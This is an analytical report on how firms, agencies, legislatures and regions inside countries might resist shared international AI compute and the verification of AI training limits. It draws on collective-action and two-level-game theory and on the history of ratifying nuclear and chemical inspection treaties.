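# Domestic opposition to shared international AI compute and verification

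## What the arrangements are and who can block them

Governments can cooperate on AI hardware in two broad ways, by building computing capacity together or by letting outsiders check what each of them does with its own. In both cases, a government that has agreed to something abroad still has to find the money, pass the laws and win its companies' cooperation at home. Domestic opposition, meaning resistance from firms, regions, agencies, parties or voters inside the country, can stop it. No international system for verifying limits on AI exists, so no legislature has yet accepted or rejected one. The nearest evidence comes from older inspection treaties, scientific facilities that several states pay for, European computing projects and the American fight over tracking exported chips.

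In AI, "compute" means the specialised chips that train and run AI systems and the data centres that house them. A shared compute arrangement is computing capacity that several states fund, govern or use together under agreed rules. LUMI, a supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland, is a working example on a modest scale, and researchers use it to train AI models, among other things. EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing body, paid about half the cost. Finland and a group of other European countries paid the rest, and they receive computing time roughly in proportion to their contributions. The Belgian and Polish governments therefore help pay for a machine whose building work, jobs and electricity contracts are all in Finland, and they give up control over where it stands.

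A verification arrangement is a set of agreed procedures that outsiders use to check whether a state or firm is keeping to limits on AI. It requires the state to hand over access and information. The clearest example is the full treaty text proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants a halt to the most advanced AI development. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP (one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need the coalition's approval and monitoring. By the paper's figures, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the proposed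 ceiling.

To enforce the ceiling, governments would find existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and monitor what the chips compute. They would draw on mandatory reports, power consumption data, whistleblowers and challenge inspections (visits to a site that another party suspects). Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sensitive information could leak, that industry and financial markets would bear costs, and that the United States would give up its technological lead. They also concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

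The simplest check is a declaration, in which a state or firm reports what chips it has and what it does with them. In a site inspection, outsiders enter a data centre and compare what they find with what they expected. Location verification establishes where an exported AI chip is, using signals, software reports or physical inspection. Workload verification establishes what computation a group of chips performed, such as whether they trained a new model or ran an existing one. It can expose information close to a trade secret, which is more sensitive for a company than a chip's location.

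*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of its schemes needs purpose-built verification hardware inside data centres, which someone would have to fund and someone would have to agree to install. It also needs a data centre that both sides have verified, to run privacy-preserving computations (calculations that yield an answer without exposing the underlying data). The paper expects severe political trouble over any detailed regulation of AI in mobile devices such as weapons.

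### Who is in a position to object

The domestic actors who matter differ a good deal in what they stand to lose and in how they can make trouble:

- Chipmakers, Nvidia above all, sell the hardware that a location check would follow and that a cap on training might make less valuable. Governments would also need their engineers to build many of the checks.
- Cloud companies own or lease the data centres. Inspectors would come to their buildings, where other companies' confidential work is running. For them a shared public facility may be a competitor or a customer.
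- AI laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek hold the models and the training methods. A limit on training is a limit on their next product.
- Security agencies use AI on classified systems and advise on whether a foreign inspector is a spying risk. Outsiders can seldom test that advice.
- Legislatures supply votes, money and legal powers.
- Host regions control, or at least influence, land, water and grid connections. They may compete to get a shared facility, or refuse to live next to one.
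- Taxpayers pay. Few of them will organise over a computing budget, so in practice a finance ministry tends to speak for them.

Most of these actors cannot stop an agreement by themselves. A veto point is a body or office whose refusal is enough to stop one, such as a Senate minority, a committee chair or a finance ministry. To block a deal, a chipmaker has to persuade someone at a veto point or withhold cooperation that the deal needs.

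Departments within a government can also disagree. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, leads the American side of the AI talks with China, while the Commerce Department runs the controls on chip exports. In November 2026 Bessent played down differences he had himself made public between the Treasury's view of chip restrictions and that of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said officials were all committed to following the president's instructions. That may well be true, but the two departments could still give the president different advice.

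### The approval routes

Ratification, narrowly defined, is the domestic approval of an international commitment. It makes sense to also count the budget votes and laws that implement the commitment, since a signed agreement may change very little without them.

An American president can bring the country into an international agreement in three ways. A treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present, so 34 can defeat it if all 100 attend. A congressional-executive agreement, a common form for trade deals, needs majorities in both houses, although the Senate's rules on ending debate often mean that it needs 60 votes there in practice. The president can make an executive agreement alone, using constitutional powers or powers that Congress has already granted.

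The last route, in which the president acts alone, gets around the opposition for some purposes. But the president can't appropriate money, and a successor can usually drop the agreement as quickly as it was made. Existing law gives the executive some of the powers it would need, particularly over chip exports. On 16 November 2026, as AsiaOne reported, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power. But forcing an American data centre owner to admit foreign inspectors is very different from restricting foreign buyers, and the president would probably need a statute to do it.

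In the European Union, shared compute depends mainly on budgets. The Union contributes from its common budget, participating states commit national money, and EuroHPC runs the joint procurement. A finance ministry can decline to take part, and a host government has to provide a site and electricity. A binding verification agreement would instead go through the Council, where member governments sit. The Council concludes the Union's international agreements, in many cases only after the European Parliament consents. If an agreement also covers powers that member states have kept, such as national security, each state normally ratifies it too. Belgium needs its regions' approval for some agreements, which allowed Wallonia to hold up the Union's trade deal with Canada in 2016.

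China's central government, the State Council, concludes agreements with other states, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies the important ones. The Communist Party's leadership settles the matter beforehand, so there is no openly contested vote. Ministries, the military and state firms presumably argue their cases in private, and outsiders rarely learn whose position lost.

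Small clues suggest that economic officials are in charge of the US-China AI dialogue, at least for now. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the first AI exchange within the existing trade-talks mechanism, according to a Commerce Ministry briefing in Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. On 8 October, a Bloomberg reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the new dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman suggested asking the competent Chinese authority, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. It is much harder to tell from outside whether the security services or the military could stop the economic officials.

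### What exists in December 2026

The most prominent arrangement between states is the US–China dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, along with a bilateral channel for communicating about incidents. American officials proposed it to He's delegation in New York, shortly before President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September (War on the Rocks, 2026). The two governments then published nearly identical terms, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. The White House wrote "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised the next exchange "by November", while Beijing wrote "AI" and "in November".

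Neither text settled what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would tell the other. War on the Rocks places the package among confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other, with the 1963 Washington–Moscow hotline as the model. The package has no enforcement or verification.

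In the autumn, the Chinese commentary account Yuyuan Tantian set out an ambitious agenda for the November US-China talks in Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The agenda covered common definitions of serious risk, a wider role for other countries, and rules on which incidents to report, how fast, and what happens to a side that fails to report them. Bessent described a more modest agenda in a speech on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

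Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both his account and Xinhua's, in which Xi spoke more generally of ensuring that "AI remains under human control". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave the 27th as the date of the next exchange, again under the trade-talks mechanism.

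None of this required a vote in Congress, which may be partly why it happened. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Only then could they agree on a threshold for telling each other. Companies can lobby against a reporting requirement, so even this very light arrangement runs into domestic politics at its first practical step. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that federal progress on cooperation might be slow and that California could go first.

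The other two items on the list are not agreements between rivals. European governments and EuroHPC are procuring shared compute, and the largest part of this is a programme of AI gigafactories (very large data centres for AI). In the United States, the Chip Security Act is the main legislation for location verification on exported AI chips. It is a national measure about American exports and gives no foreign government a right to check anything in America.

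### Domestic opposition is not distrust of the other side

Distrust between states is the fear that the other party will cheat, spy, or use the agreement to catch up. Domestic opposition comes from people who would be worse off under the agreement, or who object to it in principle, even if the other party kept every promise. A rough way to tell the two apart is to ask whether an objection would remain if the other party complied perfectly.

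Reliable verification would remove one obstacle to AI arms control that War on the Rocks lists, the difficulty of detecting cheating. It would not remove a cloud company's complaint about the cost of inspections or, it seems, Trump's own opposition. He told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes any "globalist" regulation of the technology, or anything that could control or restrain it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. He was objecting to restraint itself, and all three American routes normally need the president's cooperation. But he also said after meeting Xi that minimal guardrails would be a good thing, though the two had not discussed definitions, according to *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*.

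The two concerns are easy to confuse in practice, partly because opponents have good reason to mix them. A company is more likely to persuade a senator with "China will cheat" than with "this will cost us sales", though the claim about China may be sincere and may also be correct. Security agencies do have both concerns.

The same behaviour can also fit either explanation. Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip they can get under licence, because China is trying to build its own chip industry. He has an interest in how the export controls look, but if he is right, Beijing might be protecting its domestic chipmakers or refusing to depend on a rival.

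Domestic politics can also favor a deal. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group said that farm trade was easier to advance than AI and chip controls, and that a farm deal could help Trump at home, especially in agricultural states, after Republican losses in the midterm elections. An AI deal would not benefit any group as obviously.

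Distrust of China calls for stronger checks, such as more access for inspectors, more data from the chips and shorter notice before inspections. But these terms make an agreement worse for a laboratory guarding its training methods or an agency guarding classified work. A negotiator who mistakes their opposition for distrust of China will offer them stricter inspections and increase it.

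## Theory: how gains and losses turn into opposition

Many people would lose something under an AI agreement, but most of them will never do anything about it. The economist Olson (1965) explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action*. If a large group wins something that all its members enjoy, those who contributed nothing enjoy it too, and no single contribution is big enough to change the result, so each member does best by leaving the work to others. Olson concluded that a large group organises only if somebody compels its members to contribute or rewards them separately for doing so.

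Small groups find it easier to lobby. In an industry with three firms, one of them may gain so much from a favourable rule that it will pay for all the lobbying itself, even though the other two benefit for free. Olson used the term "group of one" for a large firm with a political interest that no other firm shares, and he had little doubt that such a firm would act.

### Three firms against 300 million people

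The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an inspection agreement is worth $10 to each of 300 million people, or $3 billion in total, and costs three firms $400 million each, or $1.2 billion. The country's net gain is $1.8 billion. Now suppose a $30 million lobbying campaign would raise the chance of defeating the agreement by ten percentage points. Ten percent of $400 million is $40 million, so any one of the firms could pay for the entire campaign and expect to come out ahead.

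A counter-campaign with the same cost and effect would be worth $1 to each citizen, or $300 million in total, which is ten times its cost. Each citizen would need to pay only ten cents. But no one person's ten cents would make a difference, most people have never heard of the agreement, and collecting ten cents from someone costs more than ten cents. So only the firms have a reason to organise. OpenStax's *Special Interest Politics* makes the same point with two factory owners and 10,000 townspeople who would each gain $300 from a tax.

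The firms don't need to be equally exposed. If one stood to lose $900 million and the others $150 million each, the campaign would be worth $90 million to the first and $15 million to each of the others. Only the first would pay for the campaign alone, but one such firm is enough for it to go ahead.

This advantage is strongest on narrow questions. Olson pointed out that business as a whole is a large group and has the same trouble organising as other large groups. The National Association of Manufacturers, which claimed to speak for American industry, spent as much as $5.5 million a year on politics and still failed to stop measures it opposed. By the same reasoning, chip companies should have more influence over a technical clause on how a chip reports its location than over whether the country should limit AI at all.

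The political scientist James Q. Wilson considered how benefits are spread as well as costs. DeLong (1982), in *Models of Regulation*, sets out the four patterns from Wilson's 1980 book on regulation:

- Majoritarian politics: both costs and benefits are widely spread.
- Interest group politics: both fall on identifiable groups, which fight each other.
- Client politics: a few benefit and everyone pays, so the beneficiaries lobby and hardly anyone resists.
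- Entrepreneurial politics: a few pay and everyone benefits, so some politician or campaigner has to stir up support that would not organise itself.

A verification arrangement looks like the entrepreneurial pattern. A compute pool starts as client politics, because suppliers and a host region benefit while taxpayers pay, and becomes interest group politics once two regions compete to host the same site.

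*Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980) compares Wilson's classification with an older one by Theodore Lowi, which is based on how likely a policy is to involve coercion. Coercion seems relevant here because a company may resent a compulsory inspection more than an equally expensive voluntary report.

A more serious problem with applying Wilson's scheme here is that, with AI, no one knows how the costs and benefits will fall. DeLong relays a question from the legal scholar Peter Schuck about what happens in such cases. A cap on training, for example, might ruin a laboratory, or might spare it an expensive race that it was going to lose.

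### What the home side will accept

Opposition matters only if it changes what a government can agree to. The standard account, *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988), describes international negotiation as a game on two levels. Governments bargain with each other at Level I and seek approval at home, or ratification, at Level II. Ratification in Putnam's sense covers more than votes and laws. If trade unions refuse to cooperate with an austerity programme their government has negotiated, ratification has failed even if parliament approved the programme.

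The home side can accept or refuse an agreement, but it can't amend the text without reopening the talks. Its win-set is the set of all agreements it would accept, and a deal has to be in both countries' win-sets.

In a second invented example, inspection is rated on a scale from 0, where inspectors see nothing, to 10, where they can go anywhere at any time. The foreign government needs at least 5 to be confident of catching violations. If the hundred American senators are ranked from most to least supportive, the 67th is pivotal, because a treaty needs two thirds of them. This senator will accept at most 4. The foreign win-set therefore runs from 5 to 10 and the American one from 0 to 4. Because they don't overlap, even skilled diplomats couldn't produce a treaty.

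The draft could add secrecy protections through managed access, meaning inspection rules that let a site hide secrets unrelated to the check by shrouding equipment or limiting where inspectors go. The chemical weapons treaty contains such rules. These protections would reassure the senator enough to accept up to 6, making a deal between 5 and 6 possible. The foreign government would push for 6 and the Americans for 5.

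This works only if the protections hide trade secrets without hiding violations. If shrouded equipment makes a level-6 visit no more informative than a level-4 visit used to be, the foreign government will raise its minimum to 7 or so and the gap will reopen. So whether managed access can win over a senator is partly a technical question.

The senator's limit also depends on what happens without a deal. Putnam stressed that ratification compares an agreement with no agreement, not with a better one. People who expect to do fine without an agreement are harder to win over, so he expected large, self-sufficient countries like the United States to make fewer agreements and drive harder bargains. Chatham House, the British policy institute, similarly argues that durable international AI governance may emerge only in a crisis, when inaction clearly hurts politicians more than coordination does.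 A serious accident might move the senator from 4 to 6 even without secrecy protections.

Divisions at home can give a negotiator more room. In one of Putnam's examples, 45 percent of voters want option A and prefer no agreement to B, another 45 percent want B and prefer no agreement to A, and the last 10 percent prefer B but would accept either. Both options can then win 55 percent against no agreement. If 90 percent want A or nothing, only A can pass. Similarly, a country split over two possible sites for a compute pool leaves its negotiator more room than a country united behind one. Division is less likely to help with verification, since opponents usually complain that there is too much of it.

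### From a loss to a campaign

The companies that would lose are likely to notice first. A large chipmaker employs people to read draft laws, and they will understand a clause about location reports long before most legislators do. A smaller firm may rely on its trade association. The public may hear about the clause only when a newspaper reports the fight over it, or not at all.

A firm that stands to lose enough will readily pay for a campaign itself. Olson described lawyers, former officials and retired congressmen in Washington who gave individual companies political help for a fee. Where no single firm will pay, members of an industry association can split the cost, and these associations are often small. Of the 421 in the American metal products industry at the time, 153 had fewer than 20 members. Many associations also sell their members useful services, such as trade statistics or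 credit references, which helps keep them together between campaigns.

The campaign then needs someone who can block the policy. Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is needed to change existing policy. Some have this power under the constitution, like the president, House and Senate in the United States, while others have it as members of a coalition, like the parties in many European governments. Policy is harder to change when there are more veto players, when their policy preferences are further apart, and when each is more united internally.

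Simply counting veto players can mislead, however. If a deal needs the senator, who accepts nothing above 4 on the inspection scale above, it makes no difference that it also needs a House of Representatives that would accept anything up to 7. Tsebelis calls this absorption, meaning that one veto player's views already cover those of another. An opponent would gain nothing by moving the House's limit from 7 to 5, but moving it to 3 would create a new obstacle.

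Opponents often find it easier to work through a veto point that is not a veto player in Tsebelis's sense. The constitution doesn't require a committee chair's consent, but a chair who never schedules a bill has blocked it, at least for a while. Persuading one chair with a chip plant in the district is much easier than persuading 34 senators. If the president acts alone, without a Senate vote, opponents can try to block the funding instead. A firm that can't find anyone willing to block a proposal can still try to influence the people who write it, whom Tsebelis calls agenda setters. They choose among the versions that everyone else would accept.

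Finally, the campaign needs a public argument, and spying, jobs or national strength will usually work better than lost sales. A government can test whether such an argument is the real objection by addressing it. If a company objects that inspectors would steal its training methods, the government can offer managed access. If the company then starts talking about cost, that was probably its concern all along, though it may also think, perhaps correctly, that the protections won't work.

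It's less clear who benefits when the dispute attracts publicity. Olson's account suggests that publicity would hurt a small industry, because other organised groups join in and the firms lose their private advantage. Putnam expected publicity to make agreement harder, because it tends to bring in people who don't much mind if there is no deal, as seems to have happened with the Panama Canal treaty in the 1970s. Both could happen with AI, since a public dispute might weaken the chipmakers while mobilising voters who dislike any foreign inspector.

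A campaign can also succeed before any legislature votes, because negotiators who expect a refusal at home may drop a clause or abandon the talks. Votes and lobbying disclosures therefore miss some of the opposition, possibly the most effective part.

### Who gains and who loses

The table applies this reasoning to a compute pool and a verification regime. Its entries are inferences from each actor's position, not records of how anyone has behaved.

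| Actor | Compute pool | Verification regime |
|---|---|---|
| Leading chipmakers | Gain a large order; lose if the pool buys from a rival | Lose sales if limits reduce demand; gain if checks reopen closed export markets |
| Cloud companies | Gain as builders or operators; lose customers to subsidised capacity | Lose from inspections and from nervous customers |
| Leading AI laboratories | Lose some of their lead as others get cheap compute | Lose secrecy and freedom to train; gain if challengers can't afford to comply |
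| Smaller laboratories and universities | Gain access to machines they could not buy | Lose if compliance costs the same at any size; little change if exempt |
| Sellers of checking technology | Little at stake | Gain a market that barely exists now |
| Security agencies | Lose some control over who uses advanced chips | Gain a view of foreign sites; lose secrecy at home |
| Host regions | Gain jobs and tax revenue; give up land, water and electricity | Little at stake unless a local data centre shrinks |
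| Taxpayers | Each pays a little | Each pays a little |
| General public | Gains a little from research and services | Gains if the limits reduce danger |

Chatham House supports the more pessimistic entries for companies, arguing that firms have commercial reasons to resist transparency rules, verification and limits on capability because competition in AI rewards secrecy and speed. It also cites a reported rise of more than 50 percent in the digital industry's lobbying spending in Brussels over the four years to 2025, to $175 million a year. That total covers every digital issue, so it indicates how much the industry can spend on lobbying rather than how much it would spend on shared compute and verification.

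Some incumbents could benefit from verification. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that compliance costs every laboratory $50 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $50 billion, but half the revenue of one earning $100 million. The larger company might criticize the rule in public while privately welcoming it. It would have less reason to welcome a hard ceiling on training, like the one Scher and colleagues propose, because no amount of compliance spending would let it exceed the limit.

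Companies that sell verification technology have reason to support a verification regime, but most of their gains would come after an agreement exists, and some of the firms that would profit most may not exist yet. Those who would lose from the regime are already established and have lobbyists.

### Buying off the opponents

A side payment is money, work, access or a concession on another matter, given to win over an opponent. In the first example, a tax of $4 on each of the 300 million citizens would raise $1.2 billion, enough to compensate all three firms in full. Every citizen would still be $6 better off, so in theory nobody needs to oppose the agreement.

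Governments rarely compensate every loser, and they don't have to. Putnam argued that a negotiator should judge a side payment by the votes it changes, not by its value to the country. A concession is wasted on a committed supporter or on an opponent who will never switch. President Carter's staff offered public works projects, among other inducements, to help win over wavering senators on the Panama Canal treaty. For a compute pool, the equivalent might be a data centre or a supply contract in a wavering senator's state, even if another location would be slightly cheaper.

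Linking issues in an international deal can give domestic opponents a benefit that domestic politics cannot. At the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of its national product, Japan promised new efforts to reach 7 percent growth, and Carter committed to removing price controls on American oil. Putnam imagines legislators who oppose decontrol but would accept it in return for export jobs. Congress can't vote for faster growth in Germany, but an international deal can deliver it. Similarly, a chipmaker that dislikes location verification might accept it if the agreement also let it sell to buyers who are currently off limits.

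Putnam also found that a powerful minority within each of the three governments already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, and that the Bonn deal would have failed without them. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt privately favoured the stimulus that he appeared to resist. Negotiators of an AI agreement would be wise to look for foreign officials who already want checks on their own country's AI industry.

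Phasing spreads the loss over time or moves it past an election. Carter persuaded Schmidt that he could not politically decontrol oil prices immediately but could do so by 1981. In April 1979 he announced a gradual decontrol, under which American prices were to reach world levels by October 1981, after the presidential election. The drawback of phasing is that one side has to act first. Germany and Japan had carried out their side more than six months before Carter acted, and had to trust that he would. A phased AI agreement might begin with declarations, then add location checks and finally workload verification. This would give firms time to adapt, but also to organise against the later stages.

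An exit clause, which lets a country withdraw after giving notice, limits the harm if joining an agreement turns out to be a mistake. A doubtful senator can vote yes knowing that the commitment isn't permanent. But the other side gets a less reliable agreement for the same concessions, and companies have less reason to invest in verification equipment that they may soon not need.

All these devices except immediate payment involve promises, and the firms may not believe them. Suppose the three firms must install expensive hardware now and will receive compensation over ten years. Once they have installed it, the government no longer needs their support, and a new legislature may want the money for something else. If the firms see a 50 percent chance of payment, a promise of $400 million is worth $200 million to each of them, and they will keep lobbying. The government would have to promise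 $800 million each to win their support. At a 40 percent chance, it would have to promise $1 billion each, or $3 billion in total, and if the public expects to pay all of it, that would cancel the public's entire gain.

The form of the promise therefore matters a great deal. Paying in advance is the most convincing, but then the government has to trust the firms. A signed contract is more convincing than a speech. Tsebelis's theory suggests that a country with many veto players should be good at keeping a promise once it is law, since repealing it needs so many people to agree. But if the legislature must approve the money every year, the same veto players make the promise harder to keep, because payment stops unless they agree to continue it.

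Compensation also gives firms a reason to exaggerate their losses. Tsebelis deliberately excludes from his model deals in which a player gives way now in exchange for getting its way on another issue later, because allowing them makes almost any outcome acceptable to everyone. That is a reasonable modelling choice, but it excludes much of what a negotiator would do.

### Where the theory can go wrong

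These theories start from interests, but people misjudge interests, including their own. Putnam reports that the Bonn negotiators were usually wrong about politics in each other's countries, and that most of the Americans didn't understand Schmidt's domestic strategy. Misjudgment may be worse with AI, because a firm has to guess what inspection would cost before an inspection system exists. The theories also risk becoming circular if an analyst infers a company's interests from what it opposes, because the analyst can then explain any outcome afterward but can't predict it.

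Beliefs matter too. DeLong notes that James Q. Wilson thought regulators' choices depended a good deal on what they had learned in college a decade or two earlier. People may oppose foreign inspectors simply because they think the inspectors are dangerous or that the country shouldn't submit to them. Compensation won't change those beliefs, and offering it could even cause offence.

Supporters have beliefs too, and leaving them out is probably the biggest flaw in the first worked example. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published an entire draft treaty with no obvious prospect of commercial gain. Olson said his theory was not particularly useful for studying philanthropic groups. Diffuse interests sometimes win, as when Congress passed strict environmental laws in the 1970s over industry's objections. The $10 example therefore doesn't show that nobody will campaign for verification,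 though those who do will probably have less money than their opponents.

A leader can also block an agreement that the country would accept. Putnam cites evidence that in 1919 perhaps 80 percent of the American public and of the Senate would have accepted the Versailles treaty with certain reservations, and that Britain and France could have lived with those, but President Woodrow Wilson refused to accept them. The two-level account has critics even as a description of ordinary diplomacy. *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations* (Milne, 2011) uses archives from the Vietnam talks to challenge it.

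Finally, negotiators have a reason to exaggerate opposition at home. In the second example, suppose the secrecy protections have raised the senator's limit to 6 but the American negotiator says it is 5. If the foreign government believes this, it will settle for 5. If the negotiator goes further and says 4, the talks collapse even though the senator would have accepted a deal. During the 1954 negotiations over Trieste, the Italian government claimed several times that it could lose an election unless it got something. Putnam quotes a British negotiator who recalled that this nearly always worked.

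This tactic is harder for China to use because foreigners are less likely to believe that an entrenched one-party government can't control its own side. But they might be wrong. Japan's military, for example, had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty in 1930, even though voters hadn't given it that role.

So a government that complains about its legislature during a negotiation has an interest in being believed. It may even encourage the opposition so that its complaint is more convincing, and then find that it can't calm people down when it wants them to accept a compromise.

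## Ratification records: industry and the inspection treaties

Past treaties can test this reasoning, because nuclear, chemical and drug companies have had to decide whether they could accept foreign inspectors in their plants. Of the four treaties below, two won approval and two failed.

| Treaty | Who had something to lose | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | West German and other civil nuclear firms | West German government, then parliament | Approved 355–90 in 1974 |
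| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | American chemical makers | US Senate | Approved 74–26 in 1997 |
| Protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention (draft, 2001) | American drug companies and biodefence programmes | US executive branch | Rejected in 2001, before any vote |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | American weapons laboratories | US Senate | Defeated 48–51 in 1999 |

Industry's position alone does not explain why treaties pass or fail. People with no commercial stake had a great deal of influence in all four cases, and the industry that campaigned hardest for inspection still lost its first attempt at a vote.

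### Nuclear safeguards and the West German firms

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that had not tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 promise never to acquire one. They must also accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on whether nuclear material from civil plants is going into bombs. States that had tested a weapon by then do not have to accept these checks, so a West German nuclear company would have inspectors in its plants while its American and British competitors would not.

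In *Reasons for West German Opposition to the Non-Proliferation Treaty*, Hughes (1967) listed the complaints in Bonn for the US secretary of state. Some politicians and scientists feared that inspectors from communist countries would spy on German nuclear technology. A defence expert in the Christian Democratic party expected the Soviet Union to hinder German research by claiming that civilian projects were secretly aimed at a bomb. The president of the Federation of German Industry was among those who worried about missing out on know-how from weapons programmes. British diplomats heard similar fears of commercial espionage in Brussels, The Hague, Luxembourg, Paris and Rome, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive.

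Hughes thought the strongest objections were political rather than commercial. Many West Germans resented permanent inferiority to Britain and France, and some conservatives wanted to keep open the possibility of a European nuclear force. Hughes had some reason to discount commercial complaints because his government wanted the treaty, but one detail supports him. The opposition continued even after American officials told the West Germans that Moscow wouldn't mind dropping the safeguards article, which would have ended any risk of spying by inspectors. Five weeks later, in *Has West Germany Decided to Try to Scuttle the Non-Proliferation Treaty*, Hughes suspected that Bonn was trying to kill the treaty without taking the blame.

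The commercial fear was still real. In May 1968, a West German official told foreign diplomats in New York that industrial espionage was no longer an issue, but his colleague Rolf Ramisch contradicted him. Ramisch said that companies still worried about plants that make and process nuclear fuel, where small adjustments to the fuel could be worth a lot of money over time. He added that some American fuel companies agreed, according to a cable to Australia's Department of External Affairs (1968).

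The industrial states had a good deal of influence over the inspection rules. Several of them signed the treaty but refused to ratify it until the rules were satisfactory, as Ungerer, West Germany's representative in Vienna, explained in *safeguards*. An IAEA committee then negotiated the rules over 82 sessions, starting in June 1970. It produced *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153, which is the model for each state's own agreement.

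Under the model, inspectors on routine visits can go only to "strategic points", which the state and the agency agree on in advance. At these points, measurements, seals and surveillance equipment are enough to account for the nuclear material. Suppose a fuel plant starts the year empty, takes in 1,000 kilograms of uranium, ships 990 and has 8 left at the end. The inspectors have to explain the missing 2 kilograms, but they don't need to watch how the company presses its fuel pellets. Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company, writing alongside Ungerer, wanted to divide the fuel cycle into blocks and leave the proprietary information inside each block undisturbed.

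Under the model agreement, a state can also ask for a special accounting area around a commercially sensitive step, keep its most sensitive design documents on its own premises for the agency to read there, reject individual inspectors, and send escorts with the ones it accepts. The agreement caps routine inspections too. The cap for reactors is a national total of 50 inspector-days a year per reactor, so a state with ten reactors would face at most 500 for all of them. But a single plant that handles plutonium or more highly enriched uranium has a cap of at least 450. The rules allow the most inspection where material is easiest to turn into a bomb, regardless of how valuable the plant's secrets are.

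These protections weakened security. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while IAEA inspectors regularly inspected its declared material, and some of the secret work took place at a site they visited. The rules let the agency request special inspections elsewhere, but it hardly ever did. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, governments negotiated an additional protocol that gave inspectors wider access.

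President Johnson responded to the complaint about unequal treatment on 2 December 1967 by offering to let the IAEA inspect all American nuclear activities except those with direct national security significance. Britain made a similar offer. President Carter (1978), in *International Atomic Energy Agency Message to the Senate Transmitting an Agreement*, wrote that Johnson wanted to show that safeguards would not put any country at a commercial disadvantage. Ungerer wrote that the committee's rules had largely dispelled the industrial states' fears, and that adequate safeguards on civil material in the weapon states could help dispel the rest.

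Equal exposure to inspection turned out to be mostly symbolic. Carter sent the American agreement to the Senate more than ten years after Johnson's speech, and it took effect only in 1980. Arms Control Wonk's *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* (2013) reports that inspections in the weapon states have remained extremely limited, mainly because they cost money and add little to security when the host already has the bomb. The IAEA calculated in the 1990s that covering all civil nuclear activities in those states would cost more than twice its annual safeguards budget. American companies therefore gave up very little, but the offer still removed an awkward argument because Washington could say it was willing to accept what it asked of others.

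An election then removed the main obstacle in Bonn. Chancellor Kurt Kiesinger's coalition included Franz Josef Strauss, a determined opponent of the treaty. Hughes thought that Strauss and some of his party colleagues might resign if the fears of important opponents went unanswered, and that Kiesinger might then be left with a majority that included only a minority of his own party. According to the National Security Archive, Kiesinger never approved the treaty, and Willy Brandt's government signed it in November 1969, soon after Brandt became chancellor.

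Parliament took another four years, partly because West Germany and other members of Euratom, the European nuclear agency, wanted to keep Euratom's own inspectors and have the IAEA verify their findings. France, which had nuclear weapons, wanted an exemption from Euratom's inspections before it would let talks with the IAEA begin. The resulting verification agreement dates from April 1973.

On 20 February 1974 the Bundestag approved the treaty by 355 votes to 90. The governing parties held 271 of the voting seats, so at least 84 opposition members voted for it. The verification agreement, which governed inspectors' access to the plants, passed unanimously, so the treaty's remaining opponents evidently did not object to inspection itself. In March the upper house, which represents the regions, approved both texts and rejected a Bavarian request for a mediation committee. These details come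 from notes to a diplomatic memorandum printed with Groll (1974), in *Gesandter Freiherr von Groll, z. Z. Genf, an das Auswärtige Amt*.

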